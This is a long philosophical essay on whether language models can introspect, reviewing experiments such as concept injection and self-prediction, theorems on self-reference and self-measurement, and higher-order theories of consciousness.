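A woman's identical twin may guess what she would order in a restaurant better than a stranger could, without any access to her mind. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise a similar worry about Binder's comparison in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each might predict itself better than the other can just because its most likely guess is also the answer it would give. A fairer comparison would test a model against another that is almost identical to it.

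Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers their training started from. They measured each model's grammatical preferences in two ways. For a grammatical sentence S₁ and an ungrammatical partner S₂, the direct measure is:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

P is the probability the model assigns to a sentence. The other measure, ΔMeta, is how strongly the model favours one answer when asked, for example, which of the two sentences is better English. If a model can access its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than the ΔDirect of a near-copy.

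It did not. On 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Once Song and colleagues accounted for how similar two models were, being the same model gave no further advantage. They found the same when they asked which of two words better continued a text, even for strings of random words, where there is no right answer for the models to agree on.

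Song and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against self-access than it looks. "Which is the better English sentence?" is a question about English, and a model could have access to its own probabilities without using them to answer it. Similarly, a person with good intuitions about grammar may still answer from a rule she learned at school. Song and colleagues also gave their models no training in self-prediction, which Binder's models had needed. The two results are therefore compatible. But Binder's result would be more convincing if a near-copy of Llama had also failed to predict Llama.

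### Guessing one's own temperature

A model's temperature is a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) had one of Google's Gemini models write a short sentence about elephants, then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. The model could judge this correctly. They counted this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, which requires only that the model describe an internal state accurately and that the state help cause the description.

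Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes, she may say that she has a fever. Her temperature causes her report, but anyone who can see the thermometer could say the same.

They repeated the experiment with four models from OpenAI and Google, at temperatures from 0 to 2, and asked for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always called their temperature high after writing a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, even when the setting was the opposite. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and they did not beat chance at either.

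Temperature is an unfair test of inner access, though. Comşa and Shanahan themselves say that the model has no access to this setting, so its failure to report it is little evidence about whether it can report states that the network does compute. The definition in Song and colleagues' reply is more useful. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. Privileged access then depends partly on how much computation each side needs. A researcher who has the whole network can in principle measure anything in it, so the model's only possible advantage over her is that it can get the same information with less computation.

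### Injecting a concept

Lindsey used the causal test. He wanted a model's description of its internal state to be accurate and to depend on that state, not to be inferred from the model's earlier output. He also wanted the description to come from an internal recognition of the state, because a network that researchers stimulate so that it tends to say "love" may answer "I am thinking about love" without having recognised anything beforehand.

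Lindsey asked a model to "Tell me about" each of 50 words, such as "bread", and recorded its activations just before it answered. For each word, he subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represents the concept. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its network, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what it was about.

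The best results came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable injection strength and network layer. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. In the successful trials it reported the injection before it had mentioned the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. To check whether the patterns simply made the model answer yes more often, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers.

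In one odd failure, an injection of "ocean" produced a reply that there was no injected thought and that the ocean was calm. Stronger injections often produced garbled text.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the word, it tended to accept the word as intentional. The transcript before the model's answer was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the activations. This resembles choice blindness in people, except that the false claim depends on a change inside the speaker.

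These results show that some reports depend on internal changes that nobody could find by reading the conversation. Lindsey says he has not directly shown the internal recognition he was looking for, and he makes no claim about subjective experience.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Naming the concept is less impressive than noticing the injection, because a network with "bread" added to its activations is likely to talk about bread anyway. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured the two abilities separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injecting 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At each model's best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14 per cent at any layer.

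The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Almost three quarters of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If a model could partly identify the injected concept, it should sometimes guess a related one, such as "cake" when the concept was bread. Lederman and Mahowald also wrote the right word into the model's side of the conversation before asking the question. At the layers where this helped most, Qwen named the concept correctly 17.7 percentage points more often, but detected the injection only 11.4 points more often. They conclude that the models notice that something is unusual and then guess what it is, much as people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies guessed at the causes of their behaviour.

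Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) give some evidence against this in *Latent Introspection*. They injected one of nine concepts into the earlier context of a smaller Qwen model and measured how much information its later responses carried about which concept was injected. The responses carried 0.61 bits, or 1.05 bits with extra prompting that included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give about 3.17 bits. The same prompting raised the model's detection of injections from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with only 0.6 per cent more false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can make a concept more likely to come up without the model recognising it. That is a good objection to the evidence about content, but it doesn't explain the rise in detection.

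Detection is harder to explain away. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports an argument that the pattern for bread has no direct connection with the idea of an injection, so the pattern alone should not make a model say that an injection has taken place.

Even so, some of the yes answers are spurious. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At one setting where its reports about itself stood out, it still said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3 per cent of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At such settings, it still detected its own injections more often than it made any of these other claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think that a real effect remains. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) avoids the problem by training small models to identify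 which sentence an injection affected, because a general tendency to say yes cannot help them do this.

### What does the model detect?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) ask what the detection in Lindsey's experiment consists of. Every trial was either normal or had an injection, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials.

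Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported these trials as injections. Even with "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's Claude models, whose activations are not available outside Anthropic.

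A model that can't tell where a change came from may still be monitoring itself. A person can be aware of feeling anxious without knowing whether coffee or the news caused it. Singh and colleagues agree that a real monitor might have no information about the source of what it monitors, but they argue that a model could succeed on Lindsey's task without such a monitor. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. It would be right about the injections, but it would be more like the robot's battery gauge than its camera check. Singh and colleagues want evidence of "second-order computation", meaning that the report comes from something close to a higher-order state.

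Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which researchers sort sentences by a model's own activations, show the model labeled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the model or better, so success at this task need not mean that the model has access to its activations. When Singh and colleagues scrambled the labels used to define the activation measure, so that the measure no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common answer.

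Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) removed such clues in a different way in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. Their models had to write the same sentence 50 times and received a score after each attempt. The score depended on an internal measure, such as how positive the sentence's representation was, but the models were not told this. Because the text stayed the same, the models could reliably improve their scores only by changing their activations. Across four models and three sets of sentences, the effects were small and inconsistent. On one set, the internal measure rose over time even when the scores were random. However, the experiment tested control, and a system might monitor a state it cannot control, as people can feel their hearts racing without being able to slow them.

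### Tying a report to a signal

A man might learn to estimate his blood pressure from how much salt he has eaten. He could be right most days, but if a drug lowered his blood pressure, his estimate would stay the same. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call the equivalent in a language model "causal bypass" in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. The model's report is accurate because it is based on something correlated with the internal state, but the state itself plays no part in producing the report.

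Researchers trained small models to report simple internal signals, such as how active a particular neuron was when the model processed a particular word. After ordinary training on correct answers, the models reported these signals accurately on new text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value while the model was running. For signals in the later layers, except at the last words of the text, the reports no longer tracked the actual value. Reports about some early-layer signals did follow the substituted values, with correlations as high as 0.86.

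To fix this, the researchers also made substitutions during training. They sometimes replaced the natural value with a random one that the model had to report, so a correlated clue was no longer enough. This fixed most of the bypass. Reports of natural values stayed about as accurate as before, and became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. The models could then report the same neuron at new positions in a text, but not neurons or layers they had not been trained on.

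This experiment exposes a gap in the evidence from concept injection, because Lindsey's main experiment tests only inserted patterns. Tang and colleagues point out that a model that reports inserted values but not natural ones is detecting anomalies and has not learned to read its ordinary states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work in which further training raised detection of injections to 95.5 per cent and naming of new concepts to 71.2 per cent, with no false alarms. These results are far better than Opus 4.1's, but researchers inserted these patterns too.

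Tang's method establishes a causal route from a signal to a report about it, like the one in a gauge. Tang and colleagues claim no more than this, and say that their training does not require the model to represent its states as states.

### Is running oneself a kind of inspection?

Binder and colleagues suggest that their models made predictions by simulating themselves. The network would begin to compute its answer to the hypothetical question, reach "Fuji" internally, and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict longer responses, since a network can't compose a whole story while computing one word. It would also explain why the predictions followed the changed behaviour, since the same machinery would produce both the answer and the prediction.

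Singh and colleagues think self-simulation could give a model privileged access without any second-order computation. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in her head may have to keep 144 in mind while she works out the rest, but she doesn't have to monitor her thought about 144. Similarly, a network can find the second letter of "Fuji" without representing "Fuji" as the content of one of its own states.

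Byrne's account of self-knowledge is more favourable to simulation. If Maria can find out whether she expects rain by thinking about the weather, a model might find out what it would say by starting to work out what to say. Singh and colleagues set such accounts aside because they are easier to satisfy, and instead criticise the claim that models have a dedicated inner monitor. On an economical view like Byrne's, self-simulation could be a special way of knowing oneself, but it would not be the kind of inspection Armstrong had in mind.

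It is also less private than Maria's method, because no one can run a copy of Maria. Binder's outside model had thousands of examples of Llama's behaviour but could not run Llama. As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who can run Llama can give it the prompt and read the second letter of the reply. Llama's advantage then disappears by Song's standard of equal computation.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude open self-simulation in *Me, Myself, and π*, which presents a set of tests called Introspect-Bench. They define introspection as computing some property of one's own behaviour directly, and forbid models to write out any reasoning first. The four tasks are:

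- predicting a particular word of one's own reply;
- predicting what one would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it;
- working out which version of a question produced a given reply;
- giving clues from which a fresh copy of oneself can guess a secret word.

Without special training, models predicted their own behaviour better on average than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). But a model forbidden to reason in writing could still simulate its behaviour inside the network, and the comparison does not account for how similar the models are. Song raised this second objection against Binder.

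More surprisingly, GPT-5.2's quick forecasts of what it would choose in the dilemmas after reasoning were closer to its eventual choices than its quick answers were. If it had only simulated its quick answer, it would have forecast that answer. When Naphade and colleagues looked inside another model, Qwen3 32B, they found that asking for a forecast spread the network's attention more widely over the words of the prompt, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, asking the model about itself may have improved the forecast by making it analyze the dilemma more carefully, without any inspection of its own states.

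*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. The experiments support this conclusion when a model is compared with observers who see only its text. They don't show that a model has better access to its own states than a researcher who can examine its activations. Lindsey, for example, always knew which concept he had injected, while Opus 4.1 could identify it about one time in five.

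## Does it matter that the inspector is part of what it inspects?

Lindsey knew more about Opus 4.1's activations than Opus 4.1 could report. Better training might close that gap, but people have long suspected that no system can, as a matter of logic, know itself as fully as an outsider could, because it is part of what it is trying to know. Several theorems allow some complete self-descriptions and rule out others, and the impossible ones have less to do with a system describing itself than they first appear to.

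### A program that prints itself

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program, such as the robot's, can contain a complete description of itself. This seems impossible because the description would be part of the program, so it would have to include a description of itself, which would need describing too, and so on without end.

Write φₚ(y) for the output of program p when its input is y. Kleene's recursion theorem says that for any computable procedure Q, which takes the text of a program and a further input, there is a program p such that for every y:

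φₚ(y) = Q(p, y)

In words, whatever a computer could do with the text of a program, some program does with its own text. If Q counts the letters in a program, then some program prints its own length. If Q simply prints the text it receives, then some program prints itself. Here is one in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

When this program runs, it prints exactly these two lines. The first line stores a template for the whole program, with a gap (the `%r`) where the template should go. The second line fills the gap with a quotation of the template and prints the result. The program avoids the regress by using the template twice, as the pattern and as the text to quote, so it never has to store a copy of the copy. Programmers call these programs quines, a name the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined in 1979.

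However, the program does not get its text by reading its own file. If someone adds a comment at the end of the file, the program will still print the old two lines, and its description of itself will be wrong. Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program has a correct description of itself, but not that any particular program does, or that it could check whether it does.

Having a program's full text also doesn't guarantee knowing what the program will do. Henry Rice proved in 1951 that no general method can work out from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given feature, such as eventually stopping. This limit applies whether a program is analysing itself or another program.

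### The contrarian program

Suppose someone claims to have a universal predictor, P. Given the text of any program that prints 0 or 1, P always forecasts which it will print. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program c that runs P on its own text and then prints the opposite:

output of c = 1 − P(c)

The program c prints 1 if the predictor P forecasts 0, and 0 if P forecasts 1. P is therefore wrong about c, and no predictor is right about every program.

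This limit affects anyone whose forecast reaches a system that then does the opposite, not only a system like c that consults a forecast about itself. A lamp could be built to turn off when it receives the message "on" and turn on when it receives "off". It would contain no description of itself, yet anyone who had to send it a forecast of what it would do would be wrong. Someone who kept her forecast from the lamp could be right every time, as long as she knew which message it would receive. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the same point about people in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Bob can defy a prediction that he hears, but Alice can seal hers in an envelope and let him open it afterwards.

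Feedback doesn't always make a forecast wrong, either. Suppose publishing a forecast of x per cent for a candidate moves the result to 30 + x/2 per cent. A forecast of 60 per cent then comes true. The contrarian program makes every forecast wrong only because it can output only 0 or 1, and it outputs whichever one wasn't forecast.

Whether a system is predicting itself matters indirectly, because a forecast can change the behavior it predicts. Alice can hide her forecast from Bob more easily than Bob can hide his own from himself. But even this difference depends on how a system is built. If the robot's forecasting unit had no connection to its motors, the unit could predict the robot's next move without affecting that move.

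One kind of question puts the subject at a disadvantage. If someone asks Maria "Will you answer no to this question?", she can't correctly answer yes or no, but her brother can write down the right answer. David Wolpert uses a question like this in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) to prove that every device for drawing conclusions must fail on something. The result holds even in a universe with finitely many states, and for devices more powerful than any ordinary computer. A second device may succeed where the first fails, but it will fail on something else. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, uses a similar argument to show that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. The difference between Maria and her brother is therefore real but small, since the question is about the answer she has to give.

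### Telling Maria what she will choose

Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, applied a related argument to human choice in 1960. Suppose that Maria's brain is as mechanical as clockwork, and a scientist who has measured all of it calculates that she will order tea. If he says nothing, the calculation may be perfectly accurate. But if he shows it to her and she believes it, forming that belief changes her brain. The calculation described her brain without that belief, so it is now out of date.

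The scientist could look for a forecast that already allows for the effect of Maria believing it. Such a forecast may exist, but it is accurate only if she believes it. If she doesn't, her brain is not in the state it describes, so she makes no mistake in rejecting it. MacKay concluded that there is no complete forecast of Maria's brain that she would be right to accept and wrong to reject. He thought this left her choice open, in an important sense, even in a deterministic universe.

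The argument works better for detailed forecasts than for coarse ones. If Maria hates coffee, she may order tea whatever she believes. She would then be wrong to reject the forecast "you will order tea", even though she could still reject the description of her brain. MacKay also doesn't show that her choice is undetermined, since the scientist may have predicted it correctly without telling her. And Maria is special only because her beliefs affect her brain. If her brother always tells her what he believes, his believing the forecast would change her brain too.

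### Counting states from the inside

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they develop.

A case with two bits shows why. A lamp is on or off, and a robot has one bit of memory, in which 1 stands for "the lamp is on". The lamp and the memory together have four possible states:

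| Lamp | Memory | Is the record correct? |
|---|---|---|
| off | 0 | yes |
| on | 0 | no |
| on | 1 | yes |
| off | 1 | no |

The robot can consult only its memory, which has two states. When the memory is 0, the robot cannot tell the first row from the second. The memory carries information about the lamp if it usually matches the lamp's state, but the robot can't tell from it whether they match this time.

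Adding a second bit to record whether the first is correct would not solve the problem, because the whole system would then have eight states and the robot could make only four different records. In general, an observer with m bits inside a system of n bits has 2ᵐ possible records for 2ⁿ states, and m is always smaller than n. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) gives the same reason for the classical case, which is that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the system it belongs to.

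An outside observer with two bits of memory can copy the lamp's state into one and the robot's memory into the other, which lets her distinguish all four states. She escapes the limit because her notes are not part of what she is describing. But the lamp, the robot and her notes together have sixteen states, and she has only four possible records. An outsider with only one bit could not describe even the lamp and the robot. So an outsider may or may not have enough memory to describe a system, but an observer who is part of it never has enough to describe all of it. Nobody is outside the universe, so a quantum state of the whole universe would contain information that no observer could ever have, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* explains.

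In *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics*, Muciño, Okon and Sudarsky (2021) accept the theorem but see no reason to expect a measuring device to do what it rules out, and they find the theorem's practical consequences unclear. Their view seems right for Maria's self-knowledge, since she can know that she expects rain without knowing the state of every neuron in her head.

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) argue in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* that any process by which a system measures something needs more parts than the number of bits it reads, so the process can never read enough to count its own parts. They infer that no system can determine all of its own powers of observation, and that adding a higher-level monitor cannot make a system's model of itself complete. They conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory".

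But they also prove that no system can determine any other system's powers of observation, so the theorem gives no reason to trust self-knowledge less than knowledge of others. An incomplete model also doesn't have to be confabulated. For example, a kitchen thermometer measures only the kitchen's temperature, but it can measure that accurately.

### The shopper with the torn sack

Even with a complete description, a system can also fail to identify which thing in the description it is. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each trip around the counter, until Perry realised that he was the shopper.

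Perry had known all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-consciousness points out that further descriptions might not have helped. He could have believed that the oldest philosopher in the shop was making the mess and still not have checked his own cart, because he wrongly thought that the philosopher W. V. Quine was at the deli counter. He stopped looking for the shopper when he thought "I am making a mess". In Perry's view, this thought changed how he thought of himself but did not add a new fact about the world, since the same torn sack makes both "Perry is making a mess" and his thought "I am making a mess" true. David Lewis imagined two gods who know every true proposition about their world, though neither knows which of the two he is.

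Similarly, the self-printing program contains its whole text but nothing that marks the text as its own. Even a word that always refers to its user may not be enough. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined people who each have "A" printed on the inside of their wrist and use "A" to report their own actions. Each "A" refers to the speaker, but the speakers might report on themselves just as they report on anyone else.

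Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2013 that Perry's story shows nothing special about "I". Someone meeting Jones at an airport will signal to a man only if she believes he is Jones, yet nobody concludes that the name "Jones" is deeply connected with action. They are right that people can think of anything under two descriptions without realising that both fit the same thing. Still, something has to connect a description to the body that will act on it. If ten robots share a map that shows robot 7 leaking oil, robot 7 needs a link between that entry and its own valves. A line of code could provide that link without giving robot 7 anything like Perry's moment of realisation.

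A connection of this kind also explains why a judgement such as "I feel angry" is immune to error through misidentification. The immunity depends on how the person gets the information. A woman who notices by introspection that she is jealous can't be wrong about who is jealous, because introspection gives her information only about herself. If she instead relies on overhearing her analyst say "Smith is jealous", she could be wrong, because he may mean another Smith. Much the same is true of a thermometer fixed in the hall, whose readings can only be of the hall's temperature.

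Some people with schizophrenia say that someone else is thinking the thoughts in their minds, which seems to be a mistake about whose thoughts they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common response that distinguishes a thought's author from its owner. These patients do not feel that they are producing the thoughts, but they experience them as happening in their own minds.

### Can a loop make a self?

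Hofstadter thinks that self-reference can produce a self. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), he modeled this idea on a proof that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Formulas of arithmetic are about numbers, but Gödel gave every formula a number, so some formulas could also be about formulas. He then constructed one that in effect states that it has no proof. Hofstadter calls this a strange loop because moving up from numbers to statements about numbers, and then to statements about statements, leads back to the start.

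Hofstadter argues that brains contain a similar loop. A brain has symbols for dogs and trees, and eventually for the creature whose brain it is. People use this symbol of themselves to explain and guide their behaviour, and their behaviour reshapes the symbol, until it seems more real to them than anything else. Hofstadter identifies this pattern with the "I", and he thinks that having it is the same as being conscious.

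Self-reference alone can't be sufficient, because the two-line Python program has it. Hofstadter would agree that the program has no self worth mentioning. He thinks that selves come in degrees, and that a substantial one needs a large and growing stock of concepts and constant contact with the world. On his view, a mosquito has almost no self and a dog has some. But then much of the explanation comes from the concepts and the contact with the world rather than from self-reference. Gödel's proof gives no reason to think that adding a loop to a rich set of concepts would make it produce experience if it didn't already.

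Hofstadter's account explains the self that people describe, with its name, past and habits, more convincingly than it explains consciousness. A model that guides behaviour and changes with it could explain why people say "I" and why the self seems so solid. A further question is why there is something it is like to be the person with that model. Hofstadter answers it by treating having the model and being conscious as the same thing. Philosophers who hold that each conscious state represents itself make a narrower claim, which needs its own defence.

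The theorems about knowledge don't settle this question. They apply even to lamps and one-bit memories, which hardly anyone thinks have experiences. Someone who argues that experience must be non-physical because people can never fully know their own brains therefore has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to a lamp. The theorems don't conflict with higher-order theories of consciousness either. They rule out complete descriptions, and forecasts that always remain correct after feedback, but on a higher-order theory, Maria's perception of red needs only a representation of that perception to be conscious. On Rosenthal's version, the representation doesn't even have to be accurate.

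## How do higher-order theories explain consciousness?

Higher-order theorists start from pairs of mental states that seem alike except that only one is conscious. Suppose that on Monday Maria drives home like Armstrong's absent-minded driver, and brakes at a red light without being aware of seeing it. On Tuesday she brakes at the same red light and is aware of seeing it. Both perceptions represent a red light, and both make her brake. Higher-order theorists think that on Tuesday she also represents her own perception, and that this makes it conscious.

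### The argument from awareness

Their argument has five steps:

1. Some mental states are unconscious, including some perceptions.
2. A state is conscious only if its subject is in some way aware of being in it.
3. So being aware of a state is what makes it conscious.
4. To be aware of something is to represent it.
5. So a state is conscious because its subject represents it.

Step 2 is the transitivity principle. Rosenthal (2026) regards it as part of the common sense we use to identify what a theory of consciousness has to explain. *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (Weisberg and Rosenthal, 2025) gives the example of someone who says she is in pain but wholly unaware of it. Few people would call her pain conscious.

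Step 3 goes further, because people might be aware of all their conscious states without that awareness making the states conscious. Some first-order theorists, such as the neuroscientist Lionel Naccache, accept that people are in some way aware of every conscious state, but think a state is conscious because it is available to many brain processes at once.

Step 4 comes from a 2001 argument by the philosopher William Lycan, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Lycan reasoned that awareness of a state is *about* that state, and that only a representation can be about something. He concluded that a state is conscious when another of the subject's states represents it. His premises don't show that the representation must be a separate state, and some philosophers think that a conscious state represents itself.

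The argument can look circular, since "aware" often just means "conscious". Rosenthal and Weisberg (2008) reply that people can be aware of something without being in any conscious state. A word that appears too briefly for anyone to notice can still affect what people do next, so they must have been aware of it in some sense. Rosenthal and Weisberg hold that people can be aware of their own states in the same unconscious way, which also avoids a regress.

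Fred Dretske, a first-order theorist, rejected step 2. He thought that a perception is conscious if it makes the person aware of something, such as a traffic light, whether or not she is also aware of the perception. He imagined someone looking carefully at two patterns of spots, one of which has an extra spot. She sees every spot but doesn't notice that the patterns differ. Dretske concluded that she has a conscious experience of the extra spot without being aware of having it. His critics pointed out that she may be aware of seeing that spot, and unaware only that it distinguishes the patterns.

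Dretske's view also has trouble with subliminal perception, in which people seem to become aware of things through perceptions that are not conscious. In 2006 he proposed that a perception is conscious only if the person can cite it as a reason for what she does. Maria could say on Tuesday, but not on Monday, that she braked because she saw a red light. Rosenthal and Weisberg answer that she can't cite a perception without being aware of it, so Dretske has in effect accepted the transitivity principle. But by Rosenthal's own standard, Dretske has not accepted it. Dretske required only that she be *able* to cite the perception, and Rosenthal insists, in criticising Carruthers, that being able to become aware of a state is not the same as being aware of it.

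Philosophers also dispute whether the transitivity principle concerns phenomenal consciousness. Thomas Nagel wrote in 1974 that a creature has conscious states if there is something it is like to be that creature, "something it is like *for* the organism". Weisberg and Rosenthal argue that being in a state could not be like anything for Maria if she were wholly unaware of being in it. Stoljar disagreed in 2016. On his reading, the word "for" adds nothing, and a state is phenomenally conscious if, by its nature, being in it makes a person feel some way. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that unconscious anxiety can change someone's mood even though there is nothing it is like to have the anxiety. Stoljar could reply that unconscious anxiety only causes the mood, whereas a conscious feeling of anxiety consists in feeling a certain way. Weisberg and Rosenthal accept that the transitivity principle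 does not follow from Nagel's phrase, and claim only that the principle is the best interpretation of the phrase.

### Awareness that seems direct

A person can become aware of a mental state without that awareness making it conscious. For example, a patient may work out with his psychiatrist that he wants to kill his boss, or someone may learn from a trusted friend that he is jealous. Weisberg and Rosenthal conclude that awareness makes a state conscious only if it *seems* direct, meaning that the person is not conscious of any observation or inference that led to it.

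Rosenthal's theory allows a mental state to become conscious through an inference that the person doesn't notice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on higher-order theories, he accepts that a man might register the spring in his step and the smile on his face, unconsciously infer that he is cheerful, and so make his cheerfulness conscious. The theory therefore doesn't require people to have a special way of knowing their own minds. It is compatible with Carruthers's claim that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others, as long as they don't notice themselves doing it. The split-brain patient P.S. apparently didn't notice himself doing it.

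Oddly, though, the requirement implies that two people can have the same mood and the same thought about it, yet only one of them has the mood consciously. Suppose two men are equally cheerful and each thinks "I am cheerful", but one of them consciously inferred it from his own smile. Only the other man is consciously cheerful. Rosenthal can reply that consciousness is a matter of how a person's mind appears to him, and that the two men's moods appear to them differently. The Stanford entry treats excluding unconscious inference as well as an option for higher-order theorists, but where the thought came from would still determine whether the cheerfulness was conscious.

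Weisberg and Rosenthal add that a person must be aware of *herself* as being in the state. If a surgeon connected Maria's inner scanner to her brother's brain, as Armstrong thought possible in principle, she might seem to be directly aware of his jealousy, but that would not make it conscious.

### Perceiving the perception

Armstrong and Lycan thought that people are aware of their conscious states by a kind of perception, or "inner sense". Suppose Maria's visual system represents red on both Monday and Tuesday, but inner sense scans that visual state only on Tuesday. On their view, nothing seems red to her on Monday. On Tuesday, the scan produces a second representation, of an experience of red, and so something seems red to her.

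Lycan held that awareness of one's own mental states is more like perception than thought, partly because people can see many more shades of red than they have concepts for. If a person's awareness of an experience is as detailed as the experience itself, it is hard to see how a thought could contain all that detail. Rosenthal and Weisberg reply that thoughts can use comparisons, such as "slightly darker than that one", which allow a few concepts to capture a great many shades.

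Inner sense would also help explain why experience seems so hard to fit into a physical account of the world. Maria could learn to recognise her experience of red directly, just as she recognises red itself, without knowing anything about brains. She could then imagine having that experience without its usual causes, or imagine someone who behaves exactly as she does but never has it. Philosophers have used such thought experiments to argue that experience is not physical. An inner-sense theorist can reply that Maria can imagine these things only because her way of recognising the experience is not connected to her other concepts.

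Dretske and others objected that inner sense has no feel of its own. Seeing feels different from hearing, but if Maria pays attention to her experience of the traffic light, she finds only the red. According to the Stanford entry, an inner-sense theorist can reply that a perception has a feel only if inner sense scans it, and that nothing scans the higher-order perception. This reply works for ordinary experience but is less convincing for introspection, because on higher-order theories the higher-order state is then conscious too. Maria should therefore be able to notice what inner sense feels like, but Rosenthal and Weisberg say that people never do.

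Lycan accepted that inner sense has no sensory qualities of its own. He compared it with perception because both involve attention. People can choose which of their states to attend to, much as they can choose where to look. But Rosenthal and Weisberg point out that people also have a good deal of control over what they think about, so this comparison supports higher-order thoughts just as well.

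Carruthers objected instead that inner sense would have to be extremely complicated. A scanner in the brain could detect only physical events, and would have to work out from them which experience was taking place, as the visual system works out the colours of surfaces from the light they reflect. To capture everything Maria sees, it would have to be nearly as complex as the visual system. Carruthers thought nobody had a plausible account of why such an organ would have evolved. If he is right about how inner sense would have to work, it would inspect the brain in much the same way as ordinary senses inspect other physical things.

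Lycan gave up the theory in 2014, in a paper with Wesley Sauret called *Attention and Internal Monitoring*. They still held that attention makes people aware of their conscious states, but they had come to think that attention does not represent anything. They cite the philosopher Jesse Prinz's theory that attention connects a perception to working memory, which holds information for immediate use. A volume knob can make a radio programme louder without representing the programme, and attention might affect a perception in a similar way. Sauret and Lycan therefore rejected step 4, which had been part of Lycan's own argument.

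If they are right, Maria's perception on Tuesday was conscious because attention selected it, and she needed no second mental state about it. But they do not fully explain how selecting a perception makes her aware of it. They suggest that she may be directly acquainted with it, without giving a full theory of acquaintance.

### A thought about seeing red

On Rosenthal's theory, Maria's perception on Tuesday came with the thought "I am seeing red". She didn't notice the thought because it was unconscious. The thought must be an assertion, because merely wondering whether she was seeing red would not make her aware of seeing red.

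Rosenthal first set out the theory in detail in 1986. *A heterodox defense of the actualist higher-order thought theory* (Marchesi, 2021) explains that Rosenthal required the thought to arise without inference, at roughly the same time as the perception, and as an effect of it. He dropped the causal requirement in 1993. On the revised theory, the thought makes Maria aware of her perception because of what the thought is about, whatever caused it. This change also makes it easier to allow for thoughts that misdescribe a perception or are about one that doesn't exist.

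Rosenthal and Weisberg use the way people talk as evidence that people have many thoughts they never notice. Someone who says "It's raining" could nearly always have said "I think it's raining" instead, and may not remember afterwards which she said. They argue that she can switch so easily because she already had an unconscious thought about her own thought. But Byrne's rule explains this equally well. If she can move from "it's raining" to "I believe that it's raining" whenever she needs to, she need not have had the thought about her own thought beforehand.

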